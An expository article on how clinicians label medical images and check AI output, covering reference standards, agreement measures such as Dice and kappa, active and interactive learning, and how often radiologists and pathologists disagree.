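# Expert annotation and clinical oversight in medical image analysis

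## What an expert label is and how agreement is measured

Medical image analysis is the use of software to find, measure or classify things in X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and microscope slides of tissue. A program may flag a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, trace the edge of a tumour so that a radiologist can follow its size during treatment, or grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. Most of these programs learned their task from images on which clinicians had already marked the answer. A radiologist or pathologist also checks the program's output before anyone acts on it.

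People take part at two points, making the labels and checking the output. Engineers use the term "human-in-the-loop" for a design in which people label, correct or approve at set points. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, uses the term more narrowly in its glossary of digital health and AI, for repeated interaction between people and a model. It also separates assistive products, which might show a radiologist where a possible abnormality lies, from autonomous ones, which might identify normal X-rays and write the reports without a radiologist. An autonomous product removes the human check on each output but still depends on the labels used to develop it.

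Supervised learning trains a model on labelled examples. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the software feeds in an image, compares the model's output with the image's label, and shifts the weights slightly to bring the two closer together. After many such steps, the model also gives sensible answers for new images, provided the training collection was large and varied enough. The software compares the output only with the label, not with the patient's actual disease. If one radiologist labels a set of pelvic MRI scans for endometriosis, the model learns at best to repeat that radiologist's opinion, as *The problem with the 'truth'* points out.

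### Kinds of label

Labelling, or annotation, means attaching the answer to the image. Most researchers use the two words interchangeably, but some papers, such as *A Guideline for Open-Source Tools to Make Medical Imaging Data Ready*, use "annotation" for a marked region and "label" for its category.

The simplest label classifies the whole image, such as pneumonia or normal, or benign or malignant. A grade places the image on an ordered scale, such as the BI-RADS categories radiologists use to record how suspicious a mammogram is. A box is a rectangle around a finding. An outline, or segmentation, marks every pixel that belongs to an organ or lesion. In a 3D scan, it marks voxels, which are pixels with depth.

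All four appear in the public mammography collections compared in *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* (Mohideen, Prakash and Priyadharshini, 2026). MIAS, a British set from 1994, gives one diagnosis per image for 322 film mammograms. VinDr-Mammo, from Vietnam, has BI-RADS grades and boxes for 20,000 images. INbreast, from Portugal, has pixel-level outlines but only 410 images, probably partly because drawing an outline takes far longer than giving a diagnosis. The type of label also limits what can be tested. The Chinese Mammography Database supplies diagnoses from tissue samples but does not mark where the lesion was, so a model that responds to the wrong part of the breast is still scored as correct if its diagnosis is right.

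Radiologists, pathologists and other specialists make most of these labels, and residents (doctors in specialist training) often do the first pass. Some projects instead use paid annotators or software that extracts labels from the written report.

### Training labels and the reference standard

Labels are used to adjust a model's weights during training or, as part of the reference standard, to score a finished model or a human reader. The FDA defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing the true state of what is being examined. Besides an expert's reading of the image, *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists tissue examination, follow-up, another type of scan and the patient's eventual outcome as possible methods.

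Older papers use the terms "ground truth" or "gold standard". The 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for reporting studies of AI in medical imaging, replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard", according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*. Researchers following CLAIM are also expected to report who the annotators were, how they trained, and how much their readings varied.

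A stray mistake among thousands of training labels has only a weak influence on the model, which the other images can outweigh, but the model will learn a mistake that the labellers make consistently. In the reference standard, even one error directly distorts the score, because it penalises a model that reads the case correctly and rewards one that repeats the experts' mistake. This is a good reason to give the test images to the most senior readers. It is also why the FDA wants test data to be independent of the data that developers use for training and tuning (choosing between candidate models).

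### One dataset from scan to release

*A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks for Tumors* (Rojas-Pizarro, Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tumour outlines that started from 58 CT series of 22 cancer patients at the Clinical Hospital of the University of Chile. The team removed or replaced identifying details, then fixed the display settings. CT records density on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1000 and water is 0, and a screen shows only a band of that range, called the window. Every reader saw the chest scans in a window centred on −500 and 1,400 units wide, and the abdominal scans in one centred on 40 and 350 units wide. The apparent edge of a tumour can move with the window, so fixing it removes one source of difference between readers' outlines.

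The team then split the patients, 14 for training and 8 for testing. Splitting by patient prevents scans of the same person from appearing in both sets. For the test patients, two radiologists, one with more than five years' experience and the other with more than ten, outlined the lesions from scratch and settled their discrepancies by consensus. The team used a faster process for the training patients. A resident drew a box around each lesion, a general-purpose segmentation model called MedSAM proposed an outline inside it, residents corrected the proposal, and the radiologists finalised it. Each outline was coded by lesion type (primary tumour, metastasis or enlarged lymph node) and location.

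The main strength of this arrangement is that no machine drafts were used to make the test outlines. Its weakness is that the team also used the test patients to choose which retrained version of MedSAM to keep, so the drafting model's scores are probably a little high.

Finally, software deleted every connected group of fewer than 50 voxels as a drawing artefact. At the average voxel size, 50 voxels make a ball about 3 mm across in the chest and 5 mm in the abdomen, so the rule would also erase real lesions smaller than that. This left 1,246 lesions, including 1,148 metastases, which the team published on Zenodo, a public repository. The release contains only the final, agreed outlines for each scan, so readers can't work out from it how far the two radiologists differed before they conferred.

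Other projects put more weight on independence. Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues (2026), in *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, tested X-ray software from the company AZmed, where one of them works. Their readers first attended a calibration session on the definition of each finding. Two readers then judged every X-ray without seeing each other's answers, the patient's history, the original report or the software's output. A third radiologist decided the 4.74% of cases on which they differed, a step called adjudication. A later check can catch drift among the labellers. For *Radiographic manifestations of pneumatosis intestinalis and construction of an AI-assisted diagnostic system*, a study of gas in the bowel wall, three senior doctors independently relabelled 100 randomly chosen cases.

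Written rules matter as much as the choice of reader. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes REVEAL-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from the Radiological Society of North America. For this dataset, the team defined a lung nodule as an opacity of up to 3 cm and a mass as anything larger. Three radiologists independently marked each set of suggested findings "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". They did not distinguish "Agree Mostly" from "Disagree" consistently, so the team merged the two categories.

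Some annotation rules involve a clinical choice. Delvaux, Elmaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Data annotation and its evaluation in artificial intelligence-based anatomy recognition*, discuss software that highlights nerves on ultrasound for anaesthetists about to inject near them. The outline of a nerve depends on whether annotators include the sheath around it. If they mark only the parts they are sure of, the model will raise fewer false alarms but miss some nerves. Marking every plausible region will reduce the number of missed nerves but leave the anaesthetist to choose among candidates.

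### Comparing outlines: the Dice score

Two outlines of the same lesion almost never coincide. The usual measure of their overlap is the Dice score. If A is the set of voxels inside one outline and B the set inside the other, then

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A∩B| is the number of voxels that lie in both. Two outlines of 100 voxels each that share 80 give 160/200, or 0.80. Identical outlines give 1 and outlines that never touch give 0. Voxels outside both outlines do not enter the formula at all. This is deliberate, because a small tumour fills so little of a scan that two readers who drew it in entirely different places would still agree on nearly every voxel.

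The same edge error lowers Dice far more for a small lesion than for a large one, because disagreement occurs at the surface, and surface area shrinks more slowly than volume as a lesion gets smaller. Suppose a second reader draws the edge of a round lesion one voxel further in all the way round. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so Dice is 2×19³/(20³ + 19³), or 0.92, for a radius of 20 voxels, and 2×4³/(5³ + 4³), or 0.68, for a radius of 5. For an edge error d that is small compared with the radius r, Dice is roughly 1 − 3d/(2r). The median lung tumour in the Chilean set was 9.8 mm across, and for a sphere of that size, moving the edge inward by one pixel width, 0.61 mm, lowers Dice to 0.80.

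*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two annotators differ only slightly at the boundary of a small structure, yet their outlines have a Dice score of only 0.7. A model that scored 1.0 against the first annotator would just be reproducing that person's outline. An average over lesions of mixed size can hide poor results on the small ones, so the paper recommends separate averages by size. It also suggests adding the normalised surface distance, which measures how much of the two boundaries lies within a set tolerance of each other, although boundary measures can miss a hole in the middle of an outline. For healthy patients, Dice is undefined if neither outline contains a voxel, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

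Researchers have not agreed on how high a Dice score must be for clinical use, and Delvaux and colleagues note that clinicians sometimes find a model helpful even when its score is modest. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) examined 138 image analysis competitions from 2018 to 2022 and found that 24% chose their measures based on common practice in the field.

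### Comparing verdicts: kappa

For a verdict such as "nodule" or "no nodule", the obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of images on which two readers give the same answer. But two readers who guessed would also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa takes that share out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two readers would agree if each kept their own proportion of positive calls but assigned them to images at random. It equals the product of the two readers' positive rates plus the product of their negative rates, as *Beyond kappa* explains. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

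Suppose two readers each review two sets of 100 images, one in which the finding is common and one in which it is rare. In each set, they disagree on ten images, and each reader says "yes" to five of those ten.

| | Common finding | Rare finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
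| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the first set, each reader says "yes" to half the images, so chance agreement is 0.5×0.5 + 0.5×0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the second, each says "yes" to 10 images and "no" to 90, so chance agreement is 0.1×0.1 + 0.9×0.9 = 0.82 and kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. Both sets contain ten disagreements, but these lower kappa more in the second set because chance agreement is higher. On the verbal scale of Landis and Koch, which many medical papers quote, agreement drops from "substantial" to "moderate".

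The effect can be much larger in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a study in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Both said "yes" for 52 eyes and "no" for one, and kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the agreed eyes to 27 and 26, without changing the seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

Critics regard this as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the objection that if two experts call most images negative because they recognise that most are negative, kappa treats much of their skill as luck. But the kappa of 0.44 is more informative than the 90% raw agreement about whether readers can reliably spot the rare lesion. In the rare set, the two readers agreed on 5 of the 15 images that at least one of them called positive, compared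 with 45 of 55 in the common set. The Dice formula can also be applied to the images each reader called positive, and gives 0.50 for the rare finding and 0.90 for the common one.

One alternative, Kilem Gwet's AC1, sets chance agreement at 2p(1−p), where p is the readers' average positive rate. This value shrinks as a finding becomes rare. AC1 is 0.80 for the common finding and 0.88 for the rare one, so the order of the two sets reverses. In REVEAL-CXR, enlarged lymph nodes appeared in 1.3% of the X-rays, and Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.98 for the same readings. Interpreting either number requires knowing how common the finding was.

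Kappa's maximum also falls below 1 when readers call different proportions of images positive. If one reader calls 10 images in 100 positive and another calls 30, they can agree on at most 80. Chance agreement is 0.66, so kappa cannot exceed 0.41, even if they rank the images by suspicion in the same order. Reinke and colleagues (2021) give the general formula for this maximum. A low kappa may therefore mean that readers use different thresholds, which a shared written threshold could fix, or that they are confused about what the images show. Kappa alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

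For ordered grades, a weighted kappa gives partial credit when readers choose neighbouring grades. For three or more readers, kappa is usually extended to Fleiss' kappa. Its observed agreement is the share of reader pairs that match, averaged over the images. If two of three readers see a nodule and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees. Chance agreement is calculated from the pooled rate of each answer, so Fleiss' kappa still depends on how common the finding is. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes the same paradox for all kappa-type measures and recommends calculating each category's contribution separately, because the overall value can hide a poor result for one category.

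## Why reviews say clinicians should stay in the loop

Reviewers of medical image analysis recommend that clinicians stay involved in both making labels and checking model output, even though their time is expensive and readers with similar training often disagree about the same image. Budd, Robinson and Kainz (2019) make this case at length in *A Survey on Active Learning and Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning*, which they revised in 2021. The survey covers deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) and concentrates on segmentation. They start from a shortage of radiologists, which makes automation attractive, and ask where people will still have to take part.

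According to one survey, clinical use faces three obstacles: a lack of training data, the errors that remain once a model is nearly good enough, and models whose reasoning users cannot inspect. The survey's four parts cover active learning, ways for users to correct and interpret a model's output, practical matters, and open questions.

### Three obstacles to clinical use

Training data are scarce because few people can label them. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) report in *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* that a radiologist needs about an hour to outline one patient's brain tumour by hand on MRI, and that the median American radiologist earns $219 an hour. The 2021 edition of BraTS, a public brain tumour collection, had 1,251 annotated patients. At those rates, outlining every tumour once would cost about $274,000, and each additional reader would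 add the same again. Online crowd workers cost less, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which crowd workers outlined surgical instruments less well than professional annotators did. Budd and colleagues point out that a trained model often loses accuracy at a hospital with different scanners and protocols, so experts have to label more images there, at further expense.

Their remedy is active learning, in which the model picks the cases that an expert should label next. It depends on the conjecture that a well-chosen subset of the images would train a model about as well as the full collection. The clinician supplies labels, and the aim is to use as little of the clinician's time as possible.

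Budd and colleagues call the second obstacle "the final percent", and it would remain even if labels were easy to get. A model that performs well on average will still fail on some new scans, and in medicine a small error can cause serious harm later, for example if a radiotherapy plan follows a badly drawn tumour edge. They conclude that users need "the capability to correct and override automated predictions" before the output can meet clinical acceptance criteria, and that correction must take less time and mental effort than doing the work by hand. Most of the correction tools they found deal with outlines. For example, a user can scribble on a region that the model missed, and the software redraws the edge. They found much less work on how a clinician might correct a diagnosis or a measurement.

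A user who can override a model also needs to know when to doubt it, so Budd and colleagues want models to show their uncertainty. In 2019 they built a system that does this when measuring head circumference on ultrasound. The software outlined the head repeatedly, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and used the spread of the results to set an upper and a lower bound. It displayed these bounds over the live image to steer the sonographer towards views where the outlines agreed. Rejecting images with a wide spread improved the measurements overall.

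Uncertainty estimates can still mislead a clinician about a particular patient. Budd and colleagues cite a 2019 evaluation by Jungo and Reyes, who found that these estimates could be well calibrated for a dataset but poorly calibrated for individual patients. When a model is well calibrated, for example, it is correct on 80% of the voxels to which it assigns 80% confidence. If the true figure is 60% in one patient and 100% in another with the same number of such voxels, the average is still 80%, but a clinician who trusts that figure will be too confident about the first patient. In the March 2024 version of their survey, Wang and colleagues still listed safety and interpretability among the unsolved problems of clinical use.

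### Wrong and disagreeing experts

Budd and colleagues note in their introduction that readers disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, which leaves the gold standard unclear. But they then treat this disagreement mainly as an expense, because several experts have to annotate each image and reach a consensus.

They return to bad labels in a short subsection called "Noisy Oracles", where an oracle is whoever supplies a label on request. They take the combined labels of several experts as the gold standard, observe that large projects can rarely afford them, and ask what happens if people without medical expertise do the labelling instead. All four studies they describe concern crowds or other weak annotators. In one, from 2015, Zhang and Chaudhuri estimate each annotator's quality so that the strongest can label the most informative images.

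This leaves out cases where two consultants disagree or an experienced radiologist is wrong. Software can score annotators by how well they match the experts or one another, but these scores cannot reveal a mistake that everyone makes.

Budd and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, which is that most of the methods they survey were tested on existing labels. In these tests, researchers hide the labels on a collection of images that experts have already labelled. When the selection method picks an image, the software reveals the stored label. The researchers then measure how accurate the model becomes for a given number of labels.

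Using stored answers is a reasonable way to compare selection methods cheaply, since nobody has to pay a radiologist for every variant. But it doesn't measure how long an expert would need for the images a method selects, or how often the expert would get them wrong. The stored answers also stay the same regardless of the order of the images or the draft an expert would have seen on the screen. Budd and colleagues write that much research on active learning "merely assumes we can acquire an accurate label when we need it".

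### Reviews of human-in-the-loop learning in general

*A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), a general review, covers text, images, software testing and search engines, but gives medical imaging only a few sentences and table entries. Its main medical example is a 2020 method by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, in which experts annotate the complex cases and the model then trains on them. This raised accuracy from 0.645 to 0.846.

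All ten computer vision projects that Wu and colleagues tabulate aimed to improve model performance, and only one also aimed to make the model easier to interpret. People in this research mostly supply information to the model, and few have the role that Budd and colleagues describe, which is to stop a bad output from reaching a patient.

Wu and colleagues make two proposals that would help in medicine, which are to give more weight to annotations from more credible users and to run rigorous user studies that assess more than model performance. They also note that the field has no agreed benchmark and that mistakes become more likely as the workload grows.

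Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, classify methods from any field by who controls the learning. In active learning, the system stays in control and requests labels. In interactive machine learning, people and the system work more closely together, and in machine teaching, a human expert decides what the model should learn from. A radiologist might do all three with the same software, for example by labeling the images it selects and later choosing instructive cases for it.

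Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin focused their 2021 scoping review of human–AI interaction on medicine because the medical literature stresses the need for experts to work with the models. *Closing the AI-Loop*, a more recent general review, recommends human intervention where a model is uncertain, where data are scarce and where explainability is essential. Scarce data and explainability were already on Budd and colleagues' 2019 list, so the case for human involvement has changed little. Criticism of the evidence has changed more, and it comes mainly from reviewers who specialise in one kind of interaction.

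### Simulated experts

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, which covers about 164 works on active learning, a doctor appears as one step of an algorithm. The model chooses a batch of images, the oracle labels them, the model trains on everything labelled so far, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. After round t, the labelled collection is

Dₜ = Dₜ₋₁ ∪ {(x, y)}

where x runs over the images chosen in that round and y is the label of each. There is one y for each x, and nothing in the formula records who supplied it. A resident's answer and a professor's answer count equally, and a second opinion has no place unless someone merges it with the first beforehand. Wang and colleagues know that doctors vary. They explain that projects often use several annotators, or repeat the annotation, to limit individual bias, and they treat the variation that results as another cost.

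Interactive segmentation involves the user more closely. The user clicks or scribbles on the image, the model redraws the outline, and the user corrects it again. In *Deep Interactive Segmentation of Medical Images*, Marinov, Jäger and colleagues (2023) found 121 such methods for medical images, published between 2016 and July 2023. These methods are attractive because they save time. The paper cites a tool that cut the time for marking tumours on a combined PET/CT scan from as much as an hour to about three minutes.

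Training a model takes far more clicks than real annotators could supply, so developers use a "robot user", a program that imitates an annotator. It compares the model's outline with the reference outline and places a click where the two differ, for instance at the centre of the largest error. Researchers often also use the robot user to test the finished model.

The robot user is a poor substitute for a clinician because it takes its corrections from the reference standard, so it never misses an error or departs from that standard. A radiologist has to notice an error before correcting it, and may click in the wrong place or stop when the outline looks acceptable.

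Studies of Segment Anything, Meta's general-purpose segmentation model, suggest that its accuracy can depend on how precisely the user prompts it. The prompt in these studies was often a box around the target, derived from the reference outline. Marinov and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation on 12 medical datasets in which slightly altering the boxes made the results worse. In another, on six datasets, exact boxes always gave the best results. A clinician's box is never exact, so a score obtained with exact boxes is closer to an upper limit on accuracy in the clinic than to a prediction of it.

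Marinov and colleagues also criticise how often new methods are published without being tested against earlier ones on the same data, and they call for standard baselines and benchmarks. Until those exist, a hospital can't use the published scores to tell which of the 121 methods would need the fewest corrections on its own scans.

Researchers have since begun to collect data on real user behaviour. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) describes RClicks, a 2024 project that recorded where people actually click and used the results to build a more realistic simulated user. But some newer methods are still evaluated with simulated interactions, including MultiverSeg (2025) and You Point, I Learn (2026), which both carry what they learn from one image to the next.

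### What a correction reveals

In an October 2026 review, Sporring, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, asks when a human correction leads to useful learning and what would show that it had saved anyone effort. He critically compares selected studies and does not claim to be exhaustive.

He separates two uses of a radiologist's correction: repairing the outline on the screen and training the model to do better on later patients. Success at one is not evidence of success at the other, even if the software changes the model's weights. BIFSeg, an interactive method from 2018, adjusts its network to the image in hand. Its tests showed better outlines for that image but did not check whether the next patient's first outline would be any better.

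It also matters who chooses the region to mark. In active learning, the software asks the expert about a particular image or region, whereas in a correction the expert decides where to look and what to change. If a radiologist redraws the left edge of a tumour and leaves the right edge alone, the right edge may be correct or close enough, or the radiologist may not have examined it. A model trained to treat every unmarked voxel as approved will therefore learn from some that the radiologist never approved. Software can avoid this by training only on the marked voxels, or by asking the user to confirm that the whole outline is finished.

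Sporring also distinguishes the marks from the interpretation behind them. In his mathematical account, a person brings an interpretation f to an annotation session, and f gives the probability of each possible label at each point of the image. If the model's predicted probabilities are Q, its expected loss (the penalty for assigning low probability to the labels that occur) splits into two parts:

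expected loss = H + τ

Under that interpretation, H is the uncertainty in the labels, and τ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's. Suppose a voxel on a blurred tumour edge has a 0.7 probability of being labelled "tumour", and the model gives it 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0.88 and τ is 0.22, for a total loss of 1.10. Perfect learning would remove the 0.22, but no number of corrections would remove the 0.88. A model can therefore have a high loss because it has learned badly or because the edge is ambiguous, and only the first is a reason to collect more corrections.

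The interpretation also comes from one person in one session. If the same radiologist makes the corrections and the test labels, a falling loss doesn't show that another radiologist would agree, or that the outlines are right.

Developers often count clicks or marked objects because software can record them easily, but Sporring distinguishes these counts from measured human effort, such as time. Ten clicks that each follow a minute of scrolling through a scan take longer than fifty quick ones. To show that a method saves work, researchers would have to compare it with an alternative at the same measured effort, on images that neither group had corrected. His review contains little evidence from human annotators, and in several of the studies one or two people did all the annotating.

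### What the case takes for granted

These reviewers have good reasons to keep clinicians involved, but the benefit depends on five assumptions, and several of the reviewers question some of them.

A consensus of several experts, which Budd and colleagues treat as the gold standard, can remove individual mistakes if those mistakes are independent, but it can't remove a habit that the experts share. A clinician with the same habit will then approve model output that reflects it, so having people both annotate the images and review the output offers no protection against it.

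The formula for active learning treats experts as interchangeable, because it doesn't record who supplied each label. Random differences between readers do little harm in a large training collection, but consistent differences can. If one radiologist routinely includes the swelling around a tumour and another leaves it out, a model trained on both may draw an edge that neither would accept, and each will correct it in a different direction. Recording who made each label would at least allow a team to detect this.

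The usual argument for letting a model choose which cases experts label is that it learns most from labels on the cases where it is least certain. Wang and colleagues note that this uncertainty combines a lack of knowledge, which more labels can reduce, with noise in the image, which they can't, and that most methods don't try to separate the two. The model may therefore prioritize a scan blurred by the patient's movement, even though the expert can't read it either. Selection is also unreliable at the start, when the model has learned very little. In a 2023 comparison that Wang and colleagues cite, none of four methods for choosing the first images beat random choice on all five datasets.

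One argument for keeping clinicians in the loop is that correcting a model's draft takes less time than annotating from scratch and produces labels that are no worse. Timing annotators can test the first claim. Testing the second requires a comparison with labels made by people who never saw the draft, since an expert who has seen it may accept an edge that they would not have drawn. Budd and colleagues acknowledge that a model's first prediction may influence the user. They suggest collecting the initial annotations from a less expert crowd, which might reduce the influence but brings back the problem of weak annotators.

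**The clinician at the end catches errors.** Being able to override a model is useful only to someone who notices that it is wrong, and who rarely overrides it when it is right. Let e be the share of cases the model gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the clinician corrects, and s the share of correct outputs that the clinician changes to wrong ones. The error rate after checking is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

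so checking reduces the number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)s. For a model that is wrong in 1% of cases, c has to be more than 99 times s. In 1,000 scans, a clinician who corrects six of the ten errors but spoils 1% of the correct outputs will leave about 14 errors where there were ten. The required ratio rises as the model improves, to 999 for a model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases. A simple count treats all errors alike, though, and the check may still be worthwhile if the six errors it removes are missed cancers and the ten it adds are false alarms that a second scan would settle.

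## How much clinical experts disagree, and why

Using clinicians as labellers and checkers assumes that competent readers would mostly give the same answer. When researchers have shown the same images to several readers, agreement has ranged from near-perfect to little better than chance.

### Eight radiologists and 500 chest X-rays

CheXpert is a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Eight radiologists labelled the 500 X-rays in its test set for 14 categories, including pneumonia, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and support devices such as pacemakers. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019) used the majority vote of five of the eight radiologists, chosen at random, as the reference label.

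There are 56 ways to choose five readers from eight. A panel of five needs three votes for a majority, so if the eight split 7–1 or 6–2, every possible panel gives the same answer. If they split 5–3, the minority wins whenever all three of its members are on the panel, which happens in 10 of the 56 panels, or 18%. If they split 4–4, half the panels say "yes" and half say "no", so the reference label depends entirely on which panel is drawn at random.

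Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, simulated alternative panels from these readings and measured how well the resulting labels agreed. In the readings of Irvin and colleagues, raw agreement exceeded 90% for pneumothorax and support devices but was low for pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air). For those two findings, the reference label often depended on which radiologists were on the panel, so the same model could get different scores on the same images.

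This is probably because an X-ray shows some of these findings more directly than others. A pacemaker is a dense metal object, and a pneumothorax often has a visible edge. Pneumonia is an infection that appears as a pale patch, which can have other causes. In practice, a radiologist would also consider the patient's fever, blood tests and earlier X-rays, but these readers had only the image. Abdalla and Fine worked from the labels without examining the X-rays, so their analysis can't confirm this explanation in individual cases.

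The 90% is also raw agreement, which can be high for a rare finding even if readers seldom pick the same X-rays.

### Agreement by kind of image

Radiologists agree most on broad questions. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, readers who sorted 1,344 chest X-rays into normal and abnormal agreed on 95% of them, with a mean kappa of 0.90. Each reader took an average of 2.3 hours, or about six seconds per image.

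Agreement is much lower when readers have to name the abnormality. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, collected 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India. Nine American radiologists took part, and six of them read each image for six findings. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is interpreted like kappa, but it also works when different images have different readers.

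Disagreement on grading tasks tends to fall in the middle of the range. *Beyond Cancer Detection* (Di Grezia, Nazzaro and colleagues, 2025) studied contrast mammography, a breast X-ray taken after an injection of iodine dye. Five radiologists with more than ten years' experience of the technique independently graded breast density and background enhancement, which is how bright the dye makes normal breast tissue appear. In *SAGE* (2026), a collection of endoscopy images from South Asia, three medical experts identified the section of the digestive tract and any anatomical landmark in view. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews readings of dental X-rays for disease at the tip of a tooth's root.

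| Image | What readers judged | Readers | Cases | Measure | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Nodule | pairs from 9 | 1,083 | alpha | 0.18 | Duggan and colleagues |
| Chest X-ray | Fluid in the lungs, at least moderate | pairs from 9 | 1,083 | alpha | 0.23 | Duggan and colleagues |
| Chest X-ray | Fracture | pairs from 9 | 1,083 | alpha | 0.51 | Duggan and colleagues |
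| Contrast mammogram | Background enhancement, four grades | 5 | 213 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.54 | Di Grezia and colleagues |
| Contrast mammogram | Density, four grades | 5 | 213 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.68 | Di Grezia and colleagues |
| Endoscopy | Section of the digestive tract | 3 | 100 | alpha | 0.53 | *SAGE* |
| Endoscopy | Landmark | 3 | 100 | alpha | 0.51 | *SAGE* |
| Dental X-ray | Disease at the root tip | 2 | 1,717 | Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | Alkhattab and Bokhary |
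| Dental X-ray, molars | Disease at the root tip | 6 | 150 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.34 and 0.35 in two readings | Alkhattab and Bokhary |

Annotators' outlines also vary. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) covers 2,394 photographs of skin lesions that at least two people had outlined. The average Dice score between annotators was above 0.90 for 818 images, about a third, and zero for 23.

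Small differences in an outline can affect treatment decisions. Ibrahim, Hammad and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Quality Control for RECIST-Oriented Assessment*, compared four readers' measurements of 463 tumours and lymph nodes on CT. For 46.7% of them, the largest of the four diameters was more than 20% above the smallest. The share was 61.3% for lesions of 10 to 34 mm and 35.1% for those of 50 mm or more. RECIST, the rules most cancer trials use to judge treatment, counts a cancer as progressing when the summed diameters of the chosen lesions grow by at least 20% and at least 5 mm. A change of reader between two scans could therefore look like growth. These percentages overstate that risk, though, because the largest and smallest of four readings differ more than two typical readings do, and adding up several lesions evens out some of the error.

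The best-known study in pathology was published by Joann Elmore and colleagues in 2015. It used four sets of 60 breast biopsies, and *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* explains how three experts set the reference diagnoses. Each expert read the slides alone, then they discussed any disagreements around a shared microscope until they reached consensus. The Harvard pathologist Andrew Beck reports in *Progress in Medicine* (2015) that agreement with the reference diagnoses was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

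### Readers who disagree with themselves

An expert's own answers also change over time. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an earlier study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed six months before. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts), but for only 53% of biopsies with atypia.

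This last figure is close to the 48% in Elmore's study. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured agreement differently, but it suggests that much of the disagreement about atypia arises because many pathologists are unsure where the border lies and may put the same slide on either side of it, rather than because they hold firm, opposing views. Having one expert label a whole dataset hides this uncertainty without resolving it, because without a second reading nobody can see which labels would have changed.

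### Five causes of disagreement

**The image may not show the lesion.** A dental X-ray flattens the jaw, so bone and roots can hide a diseased area. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a simulation in which lesions inside the spongy bone were invisible below 1 mm near the incisors and below 3 mm near the molars. More training wouldn't help a reader see such lesions. On cone-beam CT, which shows the jaw in three dimensions, readers doing the same task reached a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the two specialists who read X-rays. The figures come from different studies that used different versions of kappa, but the gap is large and fits this explanation.

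Even when a group of readers agrees, the image may be ambiguous. Duggan and colleagues describe an X-ray on which some readers saw a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung. The researchers had divided the radiologists into two groups that didn't confer with each other, and a panel from each group discussed the case. One panel concluded that the pneumothorax was present, and the other concluded that it was absent.

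**Readers use different thresholds.** Two radiologists can see the same faint haze, agree that it might be fluid, and still disagree about whether to report it. In a pilot, Duggan and colleagues found so much disagreement between "mild" and "no" fluid that they asked only about fluid that was at least moderate. The alpha for that question was still 0.23. For another patient, most of a panel at first thought the heart was a normal size. The dissenting reader had measured the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's, which persuaded the others. An agreed measurement can remove this kind of disagreement, but few findings are as easy to measure.

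Experts can disagree because they follow different definitions or instructions. Doctors assess thyroid nodules on ultrasound with several competing scoring systems, including American, European, Korean and Chinese versions. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* that these systems have different criteria and can place the same nodule in different risk groups. Two doctors who follow different systems may describe a nodule identically and still give it different labels.

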